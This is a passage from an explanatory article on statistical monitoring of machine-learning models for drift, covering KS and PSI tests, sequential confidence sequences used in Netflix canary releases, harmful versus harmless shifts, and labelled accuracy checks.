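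A larger data set, in which other researchers had asked ChatGPT political questions 100 times each, provided a better test. As a control, Żatuchin used 180 combinations of politically neutral questions and personas, where drift was not expected. The KS test flagged none of them, the PSI flagged one and the regression flagged 142. The regression was unreliable here because a single combination of question and persona gave it only one cluster from which to estimate its error. On the political questions, the KS test flagged 16% of combinations, concentrated in the default and moderate personas. Żatuchin interprets these as real drift during the data collection.

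The revised protocol replaces the regression with a permutation test, ignores differences too small to matter, and uses the PSI only when each half has at least 20 answers. That minimum is still too low for the usual cut-offs, because with 20 answers per half and five bins, the PSI averages roughly 0.4 even when nothing has changed.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A monitor can add each new score to a growing sample and retest the whole sample each time, instead of testing separate windows. An ordinary 5% test isn't valid for this, because repeating it will eventually produce a false alarm even if nothing has changed.

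Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, solve this with a confidence sequence, a margin of error that holds at every sample size at once. After t independent cases, the 95% version puts the true CDF within

0.85 × √((ln ln(et) + 8.12)/t)

of the empirical one, where e is 2.718. The chance that the true CDF ever leaves this band, at any t, is at most 5%. To prove it, they divide time into periods, each longer than the last by a fixed factor, and limit the chance of an error in each. The ln ln(et) term widens the band just enough for these chances to add up to a finite total. It grows extremely slowly, from 2.1 at a thousand cases to 2.7 at a million. The band is about twice as wide as one that is valid for a single look.

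To compare two groups, the analyst draws a band around each group's empirical CDF, giving each band half of the allowed error, and reports a difference as soon as D̂ exceeds the sum of the two bands' margins.

| Cases per group | Critical value, one KS test at 5% | Critical value, constant checking at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.057 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

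Constant checking requires a gap almost three times as large, or nearly nine times as many cases to detect the same gap, but it lets the analyst stop as soon as a serious fault shows up.

#### Software releases at Netflix

Netflix uses this method in canary tests, which release a new software version to a small share of users before everyone else. Its developers had been trying to catch faults early by repeating tests designed to be run only once, which caused too many false alarms, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022).

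Comparing whole distributions can catch a new version that leaves the average delay before a film starts unchanged but makes it much longer for people with slow connections. In one canary test, the p-value for longer delays fell below 0.01 after about 65 seconds. The median delay had increased by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another test, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything. Comparing the times between successful starts in the two versions revealed the problem in 11 seconds. The previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes.

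Lindon and colleagues added a rule for stopping when there is no fault. Monitoring stops once the upper limit for D falls below a chosen tolerance, as in an equivalence test. With a tolerance of 0.05 and two identical versions, this takes about 19,000 cases per group on average.

A company could test a new version of a machine-learning model in the same way, by sending it a random share of requests and comparing its scores with the current version's. Drift monitoring is harder for two reasons. First, the reference scores may come from last year, so a busy weekend affects only the recent scores, and a sequential test will eventually detect the difference. In a canary test, both groups use the software at the same time, so a busy weekend affects them equally. Second, the test assumes that cases are independent.

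The growing sample also dilutes changes that come late. If the true gap is 0.2 from the start, the test detects it after about 800 cases in each group. If the same gap appears only after 100,000 normal cases, the test needs more than 9,000 changed cases to detect it, because most of the sample is still normal. Restarting the test every month limits the dilution, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

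### Harmless drift and hidden failures

A drift alarm shows that the scores have changed, which can happen without the model getting worse. If pneumonia becomes more common in winter, for example, a good model should flag more patients. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) point out in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that developers often design models to cope with certain changes. An image classifier may work equally well wherever the object is in the picture.

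One test for harmful changes in the inputs trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on its training data but disagree as much as possible on the new cases. If they can disagree much more on the new cases than on unseen cases from the original population, the training data don't determine how to classify the new cases, and the model's predictions for them are unreliable. The test can work with as few as ten new cases. Like any method without outcome data, it can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

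That kind of change can make a model inaccurate without changing its scores. If a recession doubles the default rate among applicants who look the same on paper as last year's, the model gives them the same scores as before. D is then zero, even though the predicted risks are half of what they should be.

Changes in a model's inputs can also cancel out in its outputs. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a population in which one attribute shifts towards lower risk and another towards higher risk, leaving the average predicted risk the same. A KS test on the scores may detect a change in their spread, but not if the two shifts cancel out across the whole range of scores. Monitoring the inputs as well would reveal both shifts.

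Scores can change while the customers stay the same. In another of their examples, a model treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for its advertising, so every customer gains an enquiry and the model rates many of them as riskier. The alarm correctly signals a problem, but the cause is the measurement, and no test on the scores can distinguish this from a real change in the customers.

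### What labelled checks add

An analyst can measure accuracy directly once the true outcomes arrive. Mougan Navarro separates monitoring before a model's predictions reach users, when there are no outcomes, from monitoring afterwards, when analysts can often collect them.

Labelled checks need enough cases too. If a lender approves 100 people with an average predicted risk of 5%, it expects five defaults. Ten or more defaults would be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, but if the true risk has doubled to 10%, there is only a 55% chance of seeing that many. With 1,000 loans, the lender would almost certainly detect the increase.

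An organisation doesn't have to wait for outcomes if experts can supply the answers. A hospital could ask radiologists to review a random sample of scans each month. It would need about 320 scans to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. Outcomes that arrive without sampling are often biased. For example, a lender only learns whether the applicants it approved repaid.

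Drift alarms can help radiologists decide where to label extra scans. If the scores at one hospital change, they can review more scans from that hospital first. But the hospital should keep up the monthly random sample even when there are no alarms, because otherwise a change in the relation between scans and disease that triggers no alarm would go unnoticed.
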